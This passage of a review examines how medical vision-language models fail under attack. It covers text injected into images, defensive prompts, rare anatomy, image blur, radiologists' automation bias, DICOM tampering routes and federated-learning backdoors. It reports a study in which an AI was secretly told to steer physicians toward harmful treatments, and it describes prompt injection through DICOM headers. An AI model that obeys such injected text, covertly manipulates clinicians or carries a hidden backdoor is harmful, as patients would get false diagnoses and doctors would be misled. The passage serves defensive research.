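The study doesn't show how often wrong labels occur in practice, and most labels that pathologists write are presumably right. Correct labels also cause a problem, because a model that copies them will look much better in a validation study than it is. If a hospital then uses the model on unmarked slides, its accuracy could fall to the lower figures even though no one has tampered with the slides.

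### Telling the model to ignore the text

Several teams tried to prevent these attacks by warning the model. Clusmann and colleagues added a sentence reminding the model to behave ethically. They also had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. Neither measure worked for Claude 3, GPT-4o or Reka Core, even when the two were combined. For Claude 3.5, the ethical reminder reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

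In the pen-mark study, telling the models to look only at the tissue and disregard labels and watermarks had almost no effect. With misleading labels, accuracy rose from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5, and stayed at 0% for GPT-4o. When asked to flag suspicious inputs, the models flagged misleading labels more often than unlabelled slides on only one of the three tasks.

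Akbasli and colleagues' defensive prompt did somewhat better against hidden text, lowering the median rate of false tumours from 84% to 67%, but three of the ten models still reported a tumour in every healthy brain. On surgical videos, having models reason step by step about the colour, flow, source and amount of blood raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The injected text had already affected the intermediate steps, so the reasoning often started from a wrong description of the video.

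The models receive all these warnings in the same stream of text as the injected words, which may be why the warnings help so little. Most of the models are from 2024 and 2025, and Güler and colleagues didn't test any defence on the three newer ones.

### Rare anatomy

A model can also misread an unaltered image that most people would find easy. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected 100 images of rare anatomy, such as hands with six fingers, two kidneys fused into one, and hearts that point to the right, and matched them with 100 images of ordinary anatomy. They asked models simple questions about the images, such as how many kidneys a scan shows.

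Twenty-five VLMs averaged 71% accuracy on ordinary anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. Three medical students scored 91% and 83%, respectively, on the same questions. GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the rare images, at 43.9%.

Most of the wrong answers described typical anatomy. The models counted five fingers on 74% of the hands that had more, and reported two kidneys in 96% of cases where the patient had a single fused one. Reporting two normal kidneys in such a patient invents an organ and misses an abnormality.

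Medical training didn't improve accuracy on rare anatomy. MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version scored 69.9% on ordinary anatomy, compared with 43.9% for Gemma 3, the general model with the same architecture, but on rare anatomy it scored 33.0% and Gemma 3 scored 37.0%. Size made little difference, as the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models (2 billion and 235 billion parameters) scored 25.0% and 25.9% on the rare images. Warning the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for seven of the eight models tested and lowered it by 6 points for the other. More reasoning time changed accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

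When Mayer and colleagues instead gave the models a false hint that the anatomy was unusual, the models failed on the ordinary images. This is another case of the text effect, as a misleading sentence in the prompt was enough to make the models report an abnormality in a normal patient.

About 1 person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, the most common kind of fused kidney. If a hospital scanned 10,000 abdomens and the 96% figure held, about 19 of its 20 patients with the condition would get a wrong report. These errors would be terrible for those patients but would barely lower the hospital's overall accuracy. Mayer and colleagues caution that they tested perception, not diagnosis, and that their questions don't directly show worse performance on clinical tasks.

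### Blurred, shrunken and restained slides

Ordinary faults in image quality can harm a model's performance as much as some attacks do. In *Benchmarking PathCLIP for Pathology Image Analysis*, Zheng, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested PathCLIP, a model that matches tissue images to text, on lung tissue and bone tumour tissue. They degraded the images to imitate an out-of-focus microscope, a low-resolution scan or uneven staining.

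| Change to the image | Accuracy, lung tissue | Accuracy, bone tumour tissue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 69.7% |
| Slight blur | 52.4% | 63.5% |
| Strongest blur | 21.8% | 59.5% |
| Size reduced by 20% | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Size reduced by 80% | 22.4% | 60.0% |
| Lowest contrast | 63.7% | 58.2% |
| Lowest saturation | 71.8% | 59.3% |

The 21.8% accuracy on blurred lung tissue is what a model would score by calling every patch normal, because 1,832 patches were normal and 6,574 were tumour. PathCLIP had apparently stopped detecting cancer altogether, and blur had produced thousands of omitted findings without any calculation of gradients.

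A laboratory would probably reject a slide with the strongest blur, so the 52.4% for slight blur is more worrying. On the bone images, almost every type of mild change lowered accuracy to about 63%. That uniformity is odd, and some of the loss may come from a processing step the altered images shared.

PathCLIP only picks labels, and tests of how poor images affect written reports are much scarcer. Carvalhido, Lopes Cardoso and Cerqueira (2025), in *Stress-Testing of Multimodal Models in Medical Image-Based Report Generation*, proposed stress tests for models that write reports from medical images, but as a plan, without measurements. Chen, Meng and Su (2026), in *PathGLS*, did measure something close to it. They had three VLMs write a report on a pathology image, then another after changing the stain colours, and another after adding a false clinical history to the prompt. Their stability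 score is

S = 1 − (d_stain + d_history) / 2,

where each d is the distance in meaning from the original report, from 0 (the same) to 1.

Averaging the two distances hides how much each change affected the reports, but a low score still sets a minimum for each. LLaVA-Med scored 0.30 on one set of images, so its two distances add up to 1.4. Neither can exceed 1, so the stain change alone must have moved the reports by at least 0.4. By the same reasoning, MedGemma's score of 0.32 on the TCGA slides implies a shift of at least 0.36 from staining. Chen and colleagues don't report how far apart two reports on the same unaltered image would be, so some of each shift may be ordinary variation, and a change in meaning isn't necessarily a false finding.

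### Answers that barely depend on the image

Some models give nearly the same answers with no image, which makes every attack result harder to interpret. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), SlideChat correctly answered 74.8% of multiple-choice questions about pathology slides with the slide and 74.4% without it. The language model it started from, before pathology training, scored 43.5% without the slide. Most of SlideChat's advantage over that model therefore came from patterns in its training questions, such as which answers tend to be right. A June 2026 paper makes the same point about chest X-rays in its title, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*.

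Noise can't change an answer that doesn't depend on the pixels, which may partly explain why Wang and colleagues' universal pattern had so little effect on SlideChat's overall accuracy. Their question set was different, though, and the answers about hormone receptors got much worse, so the slide clearly mattered for some questions. Still, a low attack success rate can mean that a model is robust or that it is mostly guessing from the question, and the clean-image score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

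### Skill, visibility and size of the error

| | Optimised noise | Written words | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes | Weights, a similar public model or many queries, plus programming skill | A way to edit the image file | Nothing |
| What a person could see | Faint grain at small budgets, visible patterns at larger ones | A plain caption, or text about as faint as the noise | Unusual anatomy and strong blur are obvious; slight blur may not be |
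| Which error results | The attacker's choice, but imprecise on models with hidden weights | The attacker's choice, often exactly | Usually the most common answer |
| Size of the effect | 0% accuracy for some classifiers with full access; much less on hidden models | False tumours in 100% of healthy brains with visible text, a median of 84% with hidden text | Accuracy of 28% on rare anatomy against 71% on ordinary anatomy |

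These effects were measured on different tasks and models, so their sizes give only a rough ordering. In Shiroshima and Takemoto's small study, the closest thing to a direct comparison, injected text fooled Claude 4.1 Opus about four times as often as transferred noise did, so an attacker targeting that model would have had little reason to compute noise.

For MedGemma, whose weights are public, transferred noise and injected text succeeded about equally often, but noise computed with full access succeeded more than twice as often as either. Pathology encoders such as UNI2-h don't take instructions, so an attacker has to perturb the pixels. Optimised noise therefore helps an attacker most when the weights are public and the model reads text badly or not at all, and many specialised medical models fit that description better than commercial chatbots.

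## Whether doctors notice the altered image or the false report

A doctor who checks a draft report could stop an attack by noticing that someone has altered the image, or by reading the image independently and noticing that the report doesn't match it. Researchers have tested doctors on each task, and the results suggest that neither check is dependable.

### Faint noise on tissue images

Foote and colleagues showed a pathologist images with true adversarial perturbations. They chose 20 breast tissue patches that their classifier correctly labelled as tumour before the attack and mislabelled as healthy after it. The pathologist labelled the 20 originals and the 20 altered versions twice, without knowing the right answers. The pathologist found tumour in 17 of the originals and 18 of the altered patches in the first round, and in 18 of each in the second.

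The pathologist was looking for tumour cells, not signs of tampering, so the test doesn't measure whether anyone could see the noise. It suggests that noise strong enough to reverse the classifier's answer left the tumour as visible as before, though one pathologist and 20 patches are too few to show this for pathology in general. A doctor who examined such a patch without help would probably disagree with the model.

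The main protection against small perturbations is a doctor noticing that the report disagrees with the image, which requires looking in the right place. A pathologist who lets the software choose which parts of a slide to examine may never see the patch where it missed the tumour.

### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

An attacker can take away this protection by changing the anatomy shown in the image. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained image generators to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and to remove it from mammograms of women with confirmed cancer, then gave the altered images to a classifier.

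The classifier's answer changed for 251 of the 363 images it had originally classified correctly (69.1%). It changed for 42 of the 44 images with a cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with one inserted.

Inserted tumours are not adversarial perturbations, because a VLM that reported one would be describing the image correctly, and the radiologist would see the tumour too.

Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. Afterwards they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, and repeated the test on 440 new images.

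| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Altered images spotted: before training | After training | Real images accepted: before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that training showed promise for the more experienced readers, but only Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 spotted more of the altered images after training but also rejected about half of the real ones, so the training seems to have made this reader more suspicious but no more accurate. After training, Reader 5 rejected real images more often than altered ones.

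Even Reader 4's performance would be hard to use in a hospital, where tampering would be far rarer than in the test. If an attacker altered 10 of 10,000 mammograms, Reader 4 would catch about 7 and wrongly flag about 500 unaltered ones, at the rates in the table.

The five radiologists judged only whether images were real. Zhou and colleagues leave the effect on diagnosis to future work, but an earlier experiment on lung CT had measured it. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used a similar generator to add nodules to 30 scans and remove them from another 30. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering read these 60 scans mixed with 20 untouched ones. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules, and found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans with nodules removed. Only one of them mentioned anything odd, which was some noise near one removed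 nodule.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misjudged 60% of the added cancers and 87% of the removed ones, according to the paper's introduction (its results section gives 70% and 90%). A cruder method was easier to detect. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted real nodules into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

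### Wholly generated X-rays

In the best-known recent test, Tordjman et al. (2026) asked 17 radiologists from six countries to look at 264 X-rays, half of them real and half generated entirely by AI, in two separate sets. The first set had 77 real X-rays of various body parts and 77 made with ChatGPT. The second had 55 real chest X-rays and 55 from RoentGen, an open model for generating chest X-rays.

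The radiologists rated image quality and gave diagnoses for the first set without knowing the purpose of the study. When the team asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that some of the images were AI-generated. The team then told the radiologists that some were synthetic and asked them to separate these from the real ones. Mean accuracy was 75% on the ChatGPT set and 70% on the RoentGen set, where guessing would give 50%.

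Individual radiologists' accuracy in spotting the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, a summary from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study. About three quarters of the radiologists hadn't known that ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays, according to Blum's *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (2026). Their diagnoses were roughly 92% accurate on both fake and real images (JUCM), so the fakes were clinically convincing.

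These results bear only indirectly on adversarial perturbations. According to Tordjman, the generated images tended to look too perfect, with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and lungs that were too symmetrical. A real X-ray with faint noise lacks these flaws because it shows a real patient's anatomy. A radiologist would have to notice the noise itself, which could be impossible at a budget of 1/255 and fairly easy at 32/255. The interns who rated MedFocusLeak's images saw some noise in many of them at 16/255.

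The radiologists' responses before they knew the study's purpose are probably more relevant to whether doctors would notice adversarial noise. Ten of the 17 didn't mention AI-generated images even when the team asked about anything unusual, and nobody would ask a radiologist that question on a busy shift.

### How wrong AI results change a radiologist's decision

If the doctor doesn't notice the noise, the next safeguard is their own reading of the image. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it, weakens this safeguard.

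*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant test for false nodules. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw a "Normal" or "Abnormal" label on each X-ray and believed it came from an AI program. The researchers had written the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong, labelling eight healthy patients abnormal and four cancer patients normal.

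The figures below cover only those 12 patients. They exclude one radiologist who had partly guessed the purpose of the study.

| What the radiologists had | Healthy patients sent for CT | Cancer patients not sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| Wrong result, to be deleted afterwards | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| Wrong result, to be kept on file | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| Wrong result, kept on file, with a box around any suspicious area | 80.5% | 20.7% |

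The wrong results raised both kinds of error by a wide margin. The radiologists would have sent about half of these healthy patients for a CT scan anyway (first row), so the false "Abnormal" accounts for around 30 percentage points of the 80%.

Radiologists were a little more willing to contradict an AI result when they thought nobody would keep it. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when its answer is on record. If they are right, a hospital that stores every AI draft beside the signed report may make radiologists less likely to correct the draft.

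The sample was very small, and the percentages are estimates from a statistical model with wide margins of error. The 51.4%, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 82%. The radiologists also knew that their decisions would not affect any patient.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms to a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram, and 12 of its last 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

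Experience helped, but the most experienced group still misread more than half of the 12 mammograms shown with wrong suggestions. The study didn't test readers without suggestions, so some of the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may exist because those 12 mammograms were harder. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

### Dismissing a false finding is easier than catching an omission

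A more recent experiment suggests that doctors may be better at rejecting invented findings than these numbers imply. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme while they read mammograms, first alone and then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, 14 of the cases were healthy patients whose mammograms the tool wrongly marked, and the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. On 14 cancers that the tool missed, however, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%.

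The false marks didn't mislead the readers further, which seems to contradict Bernstein and colleagues. The tool gave every mark a score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured the readers. In a published example, it marked three areas on a normal mammogram with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who reported something suspicious dropped from six to two. Readers working alone had also wrongly flagged most of the mammograms, so the tool could add few false alarms.

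Neither reason offers much protection against a manipulated VLM, because its report usually comes without a score and the attacker can choose an X-ray that radiologists would normally clear.

The missed cancers are the more worrying result. A doctor can check a false mark directly, but would have to search the whole image to find a cancer missing from a draft that says the lungs are clear. These readers also looked slightly less at cancers the tool had missed.

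### From a label to a written draft

Almost all of these experiments used a label, a category or a mark on the image. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) tested written drafts instead, in a pilot study where three radiologists edited either a standard template or a draft report. The researchers generated the drafts with GPT-4 and deliberately put one to three errors in half of them. The radiologists were no less accurate with the drafts, which is evidence that they can correct a faulty text. But three readers are too few to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy, and the errors weren't the kind an attacker would choose to cause a particular false diagnosis.

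A full paragraph may persuade doctors more than a label because it sounds confident and includes details. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly.

Researchers at Columbia University found that physicians were more likely to defer to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgment, especially when a language model's explanation came first (Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*). Drafting software may encourage this order, since the radiologist starts from a finished text. Reading the image first would be safer, but it could use up much of the time the draft saves, which was only 14 seconds per X-ray in AIRead's reader study.

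Training and explanations haven't solved the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed fictitious written cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who got ChatGPT advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got advice without them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes another study, in which clinicians who received biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time without explanations of the predictions and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

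### An AI instructed to mislead

The largest effect comes from the preprint *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, October 2026). In this study, 225 physicians from 42 countries made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymized cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. They had help from a conversational AI. The researchers had secretly instructed the AI to steer the physicians towards a harmful option in some cases and towards the correct one in others. A panel of experts had agreed on both options beforehand.

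Across 2,485 decision points, physicians made the harmful choice 49% of the time with the misleading AI and 2% of the time with the aligned one. They made the correct choice 25% of the time with the misleading AI and 83% with the aligned one. Of the 225 physicians, 190 made at least one harmful decision with the misleading AI, and 141 of them reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering. More experienced physicians weren't clearly better protected.

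The comparison exaggerates how much harm the misleading AI did relative to having no AI. In the other condition, an AI pushed physicians towards the right answer, so part of the 47-point gap is the benefit of good advice. No group worked without AI, so the harm can't be separated from the benefit.

A model that steers a conversation also works differently from a VLM that misreads an image. Barrit and colleagues' model had a goal in its instructions and could pursue it over several exchanges, for example by playing down a test result that the physician raised. A false report is a fixed text that the doctor can check against the image. If the doctor questions an attacked VLM about its report, the model may well repeat the false finding, but the perturbation doesn't instruct it to persuade anyone.

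The 49% is therefore not an estimate of how often a doctor would accept a false X-ray report. But most of the physicians who made harmful decisions noticed nothing wrong, even though the cases were in their own field, and that finding still applies to X-ray reports.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies showed doctors both a perturbed image and the false report that a VLM wrote from it. The pathologist in Foote and colleagues' study saw perturbed images but no AI output, and the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study saw wrong AI output about unaltered X-rays.

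Combining their results gives a rough guess. Suppose an attack makes a VLM report a nodule on 50 of 100 healthy chest X-rays, and the noise is too faint to affect the radiologist's own reading. If each false report raises the chance of an unnecessary CT scan by 30 percentage points, as the false labels did, the attack would add about 15 scans per 100 patients. The true number could be lower, because Bernstein and colleagues' healthy X-rays were evidently harder to clear than ordinary ones should be. It could be higher if a detailed paragraph persuades radiologists more than the word "Abnormal" does.

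Researchers could test this guess by giving radiologists healthy X-rays with the drafts a VLM wrote before and after an attack, then counting the follow-up scans they order. Some radiologists should get the false draft with the unaltered X-ray. If they order more scans than radiologists who get the same draft with the perturbed X-ray, the noise itself is probably making readers suspicious.

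## How an altered image could reach a clinical model

Suppose a hospital takes a chest CT. The scanner sends it to the hospital's image archive, which passes a copy to an AI service. The service drafts a report, and a radiologist reads the draft next to the scan. To make the model report a nodule that isn't there, someone has to change the scan before the AI service reads it, either on this route or, if the scan came from another clinic, at that clinic.

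*Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025), a joint white paper of the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), is the current professional guidance on securing the route. It is meant to replace a 2019 document on the privacy and security of electronic medical information, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*. Four of the white paper's authors presented the guidance at SIIM's 2026 meeting. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) lists the points where data is at risk as it changes hands: the order, the scanner, the archive, the workstation, report preparation, and any other connected software.

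### Between the scanner and the archive

Hospitals store and send scans as DICOM files. Each file holds the pixel values and a header with details such as the patient's name and the scanner settings. DICOM also defines the network commands that scanners, archives and viewing stations use to exchange the files.

Mirsky and colleagues tested the first link with one hospital's permission. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, between the CT scanner's workstation and the network. They hid it under a floor panel and could control it from the waiting room about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the device intercepted the images. The scanner sent them twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted but carried readable data. Within ten minutes, they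 also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff.

The hospital's software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that its customers didn't encrypt this traffic because it wasn't common practice. That was in 2019, but Hardner (2026) quotes the white paper's figure of seven to ten years for the average service life of imaging equipment, and many machines from that time are probably still running.

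Some archives can also be reached from the internet. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, scanned the internet for DICOM services and removed decoys and faulty responses, which cut the apparent total by 39%. That left 3,979 services, all of which lacked encryption and accepted connections without a login. Of these, 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely, and about half showed no sign of maintenance over five months. Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, used a different method and counted 3,627 exposed servers in late 2025, 31% of them on cloud platforms.

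The DICOM command C-STORE puts a file on a server. Yaben and colleagues write that services which accept strangers typically let them use every command, but for ethical reasons the researchers sent only a connection test. Their figure therefore counts services that answer a stranger, and fewer may let a stranger replace a scan. Some of the services are viewing programs or research installations instead of hospital archives. To replace a scan, an attacker would have to fetch the original, alter it and send it back, and because C-STORE adds a file, the archive might then keep both copies.

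Attackers could also exploit software flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's advisory *Orthanc Server* warns that older versions of Orthanc, a free archive program, don't require a login by default when remote access is on, and that an attacker could modify records. In 2026 CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described nine more flaws in Orthanc, most of them involving malformed DICOM files or web requests. HIPAA Journal (2026) reports a critical flaw in DCMTK, a toolkit that Huq and Alves identified on 44% of the servers they found.

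A digital signature from the scanner would reveal any later change to the file. DICOM allows for such signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen an archive use them.

### Scans from outside the hospital

If the patient had the CT at another clinic, the hospital may receive it on a disc or through an upload. Clusmann and colleagues point out that these discs are often unprotected and that the servers clinics use instead vary in how well they are protected. The clinic, or anyone who handled the disc, could change the images without breaking into the hospital's systems.

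Hospitals mostly check these files for malware. In 2019, a researcher named Ortiz showed that a DICOM file can contain a working Windows program and still open normally as an image (*Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, 2026). Reza Forghani, who co-wrote the white paper, advises hospitals never to load discs or USB drives directly into their systems without a careful review. But a malware scan wouldn't catch an adversarial perturbation, because the altered file contains no program, only slightly different pixel values.

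AI also gives hospitals reasons to accept images from more sources. Health Imaging's *Imaging AI adds value to patient data* relays a warning that some of these sources are outside a radiology practice's control and could send manipulated files to an otherwise secure archive.

### The AI service, the browser and the chatbot

Many hospitals will rely on an outside company to run the model, so the scan will have to leave the hospital again. Encryption can protect it in transit, but not before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. An attacker inside the company's system could alter the exact image the model receives and the prompt that goes with it. *Do No Harm* (MedicalExpo e-Magazine, 2026) reports that Brendan Kelly warned at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026 that AI systems that read DICOM headers could pick up instructions planted there. That would be prompt injection,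 which does not require adding noise to the image.

Clusmann and colleagues warn that when a doctor uses a model through a web page, a malicious browser extension could change the prompt before it reaches the model. An extension with enough permissions could presumably change the attached image too.

A patient may also upload a scan to a general chatbot. The person most likely to alter it is whoever supplied the image or made the app that converted it from DICOM to an ordinary image file. A false finding would reach the patient without a radiologist checking it first. This route is the easiest to imagine but the worst for preserving small perturbations, because ordinary image files are usually compressed.

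### What the route does to small noise

CT values are on the Hounsfield scale, where air is −1,000 and water is 0. Scanners generally store them in 12 or 16 bits, which allows 4,096 or 65,536 levels, but the picture a vision encoder receives typically has 256. To convert one to the other, the software picks a window, the range of Hounsfield units to spread over the 256 grey levels. Anything below the window becomes black and anything above it white. Inside the window,

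grey level = 255 × (value − bottom of window) / width of window.

A perturbation budget of 8/255 in the picture therefore corresponds to a change in the stored scan of

8/255 × width of window.

The change is about 12.5 Hounsfield units for a 400-unit window, a common choice for soft tissue, and about 47 for a 1,500-unit lung window. A solid nodule is roughly 900 units denser than the lung around it, so even the larger change is much too small to look like a nodule.

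A scan stored in whole Hounsfield units is precise enough to hold this noise, because one grey level in the model's input image covers 1.6 units in the narrower window and 5.9 in the wider one.

Windowing restricts the attacker much more. Healthy lung is at about −850 units, so it stays black in a soft tissue window of, for example, −160 to 240 unless the attacker raises its values by more than 690 units. MedGemma uses three windows, one for each colour channel, and only the widest would preserve a small change inside the lungs.

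Muscle, at about 50 units, lies inside both the soft tissue window and a lung window running from −1,350 to 150. Changing its value by 47 units moves the lung channel by 8 grey levels and the soft tissue channel by 30. To stay within 8 levels in both, the attacker can change it by at most 12.5 units, which moves the lung channel by only 2 levels. A brain window 80 units wide would lower the limit to 2.5 units. An attacker who alters the finished three-channel picture avoids these limits, but that picture exists only inside the AI service.

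Resizing also weakens the attack. A CT slice usually has 512 × 512 values, which MedGemma's software turns into 896 × 896 × 3 inputs, about nine for each stored value. In the linear model, if the nine weights are unrelated, their effects partly cancel and the attacker's noise keeps about a quarter of its strength, even before allowing for the windows. It would still be about 400 times as effective as random noise.

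Shrinking an X-ray from 2,000 × 3,000 pixels to 896 × 896 averages each group of seven or eight pixels into one. This would reduce noise of 8 grey levels to about 3 if neighbouring pixels changed independently. An attacker who knows the final size can avoid most of this reduction by changing the pixels in each group together.

Compression can weaken adversarial noise the most. *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) tested targeted noise of up to 16 grey levels on a photograph classifier after JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space. The attack's success rate was 20.4% at JPEG quality 80, 3.6% at 70 and 0.2% at 50. Using a rough approximation of JPEG when computing the noise didn't help. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often reversed the effect of small perturbations but not of larger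 ones. It also describes separate work in which some noise survived printing and rephotographing. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018), the newer JPEG2000 format weakened attacks more than JPEG did.

These are old tests on photographs, and later attackers have better ways to make noise robust. The tests also matter less inside a hospital because, as Mirsky and colleagues note, medical scans usually aren't compressed. Researchers don't appear to have followed a perturbation from a stored CT file through windowing and resizing to a VLM's written report. Until they do, success rates for attacks that add noise directly to a model's input are best treated as upper limits for an attacker who can change only the file.

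### Who might gain

Money is the most obvious motive. Mirsky and colleagues describe a patient who takes out disability insurance, fakes a car accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage or spinal fracture to their own scan. Adversarial noise would not help this patient much, because a human expert reviewing the claim would see a normal scan. It would be more useful to a clinic that bills for unnecessary procedures, if the insurer used a model to check the images and nobody looked at most of them.

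An extortionist could alter a few scans in an archive and charge the hospital to reveal which ones. MedicalExpo e-Magazine reports that Renato Cuocolo described this at the 2026 congress as a future form of ransomware. Not every altered scan would need to fool a model, because a few proven cases might be enough to make the hospital doubt the rest.

Sabotage could target a patient, a hospital or a product. A competitor might try to make a rival's drafting software look unreliable by using a universal perturbation to cause many errors, without needing to target a particular diagnosis. Mirsky and colleagues also list political attacks, such as adding cancer to a candidate's scan, but the candidate would surely ask for a second opinion, which adversarial noise would not survive.

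Adversarial noise may be better suited to clinical trials. If a trial uses a model to read scans and measure whether a drug shrinks tumours, a sponsor's employee could perturb the scans of treated patients so that the model omits new lesions. The scans would be real and appear untouched, but anyone who reread them would see the lesions, so the fraud depends on nobody doing so.

### Editing the report or painting in a tumour instead

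Inside the hospital, an attacker who can alter a scan can often do something simpler, such as typing a false nodule into the report. The archive's server commonly stores reports as well as images. Hospital systems also exchange reports in a message format called HL7, and *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* reports that in 2018 Dameff and colleagues built a tool that could read and change these messages in transit.

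Painting a false finding into the scan is harder but fools the doctor as well as the model. Mirsky and colleagues cut a small cube out of the CT, blanked its centre and had a neural network fill the gap. They had trained one network on cubes with large nodules and another on cubes with only tiny harmless ones, so the first added cancers and the second removed them. The software then copied the scan's grain onto the patch to hide the join. Training used 888 free scans and took 26 hours per network on one graphics card. The finished program ran automatically.

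Besides the three radiologists, they tested a lung cancer detector that had won a $1 million competition. It reported cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and missed it in 26 of the 30 with nodules removed. (The paper describes the detector as completely fooled, but its results table shows the other four.)

The table compares what an attacker could do at each point on the route.

| Where the attacker is | What noise would have to survive | Simpler options there |
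|---|---|---|
| Outside clinic or disc | Windowing and resizing | Paint in or remove a nodule, write words on the image |
| Scanner link | Windowing and resizing | The same, for every scan from that scanner |
| Archive | Windowing and resizing | The same, and possibly edit stored reports |
| AI service | Little or nothing | Change the prompt or the draft |
| Browser extension | Resizing, perhaps compression | Change the prompt or the displayed answer |
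| Supplier of a patient's chatbot upload | Compression and resizing | Write words on the image, paint in a nodule |

An outside sender may have access only to the image. A clinic that mails a disc to a hospital, for example, can't edit the hospital's report, so it would have to alter the pixels. Ghosh and colleagues targeted this situation. In their CT example, the model's answer still described a CT but with altered clinical details, though the attack may also have changed the prompt. An outside clinic could instead paint a false finding into the image, without using an adversarial perturbation.

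An attacker might also prefer subtle noise to a painted nodule because noise leaves the image medically accurate. People can't see the noise, but the radiologists mostly missed the painted nodules too, taking them for real ones. If a doctor later questions the report, the scan shows healthy lungs, and the false nodule in the report looks like an ordinary model error, which medical VLMs make often. A painted nodule stays in the file as evidence, and it will be missing from the patient's next scan unless the attacker alters that one as well.

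That advantage matters to an attacker who mainly wants to deceive software, or who worries more about being caught than about the attack failing. An attacker who needs the radiologist to agree with the false draft would do better to alter the image to add or remove a visible cancer.

### Altered training images

An attacker could instead corrupt the model before any patient's scan reaches it, for example through federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging weight updates but not images. *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) simulated five hospitals training a model this way to match medical images to labels. It tested a backdoor, in which compromised participants teach the model to give the wrong answer whenever an image contains a chosen trigger pattern. With the simplest way of combining the updates, the trigger worked on 70.8% to 100% of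 images, but accuracy on normal pathology images fell from 84.7% to 18.7%, which any hospital would notice. The attack would be harder to notice with another method, FedProx. Accuracy on pathology images was 76.0% with the attack and 75.5% without it, and the trigger still worked on 50.7% of images. On kidney cells, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time and accuracy fell by only one point, to 45.0%. The model only picks labels, so the results don't show that a backdoor could insert a chosen sentence into a report.

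### No documented clinical case

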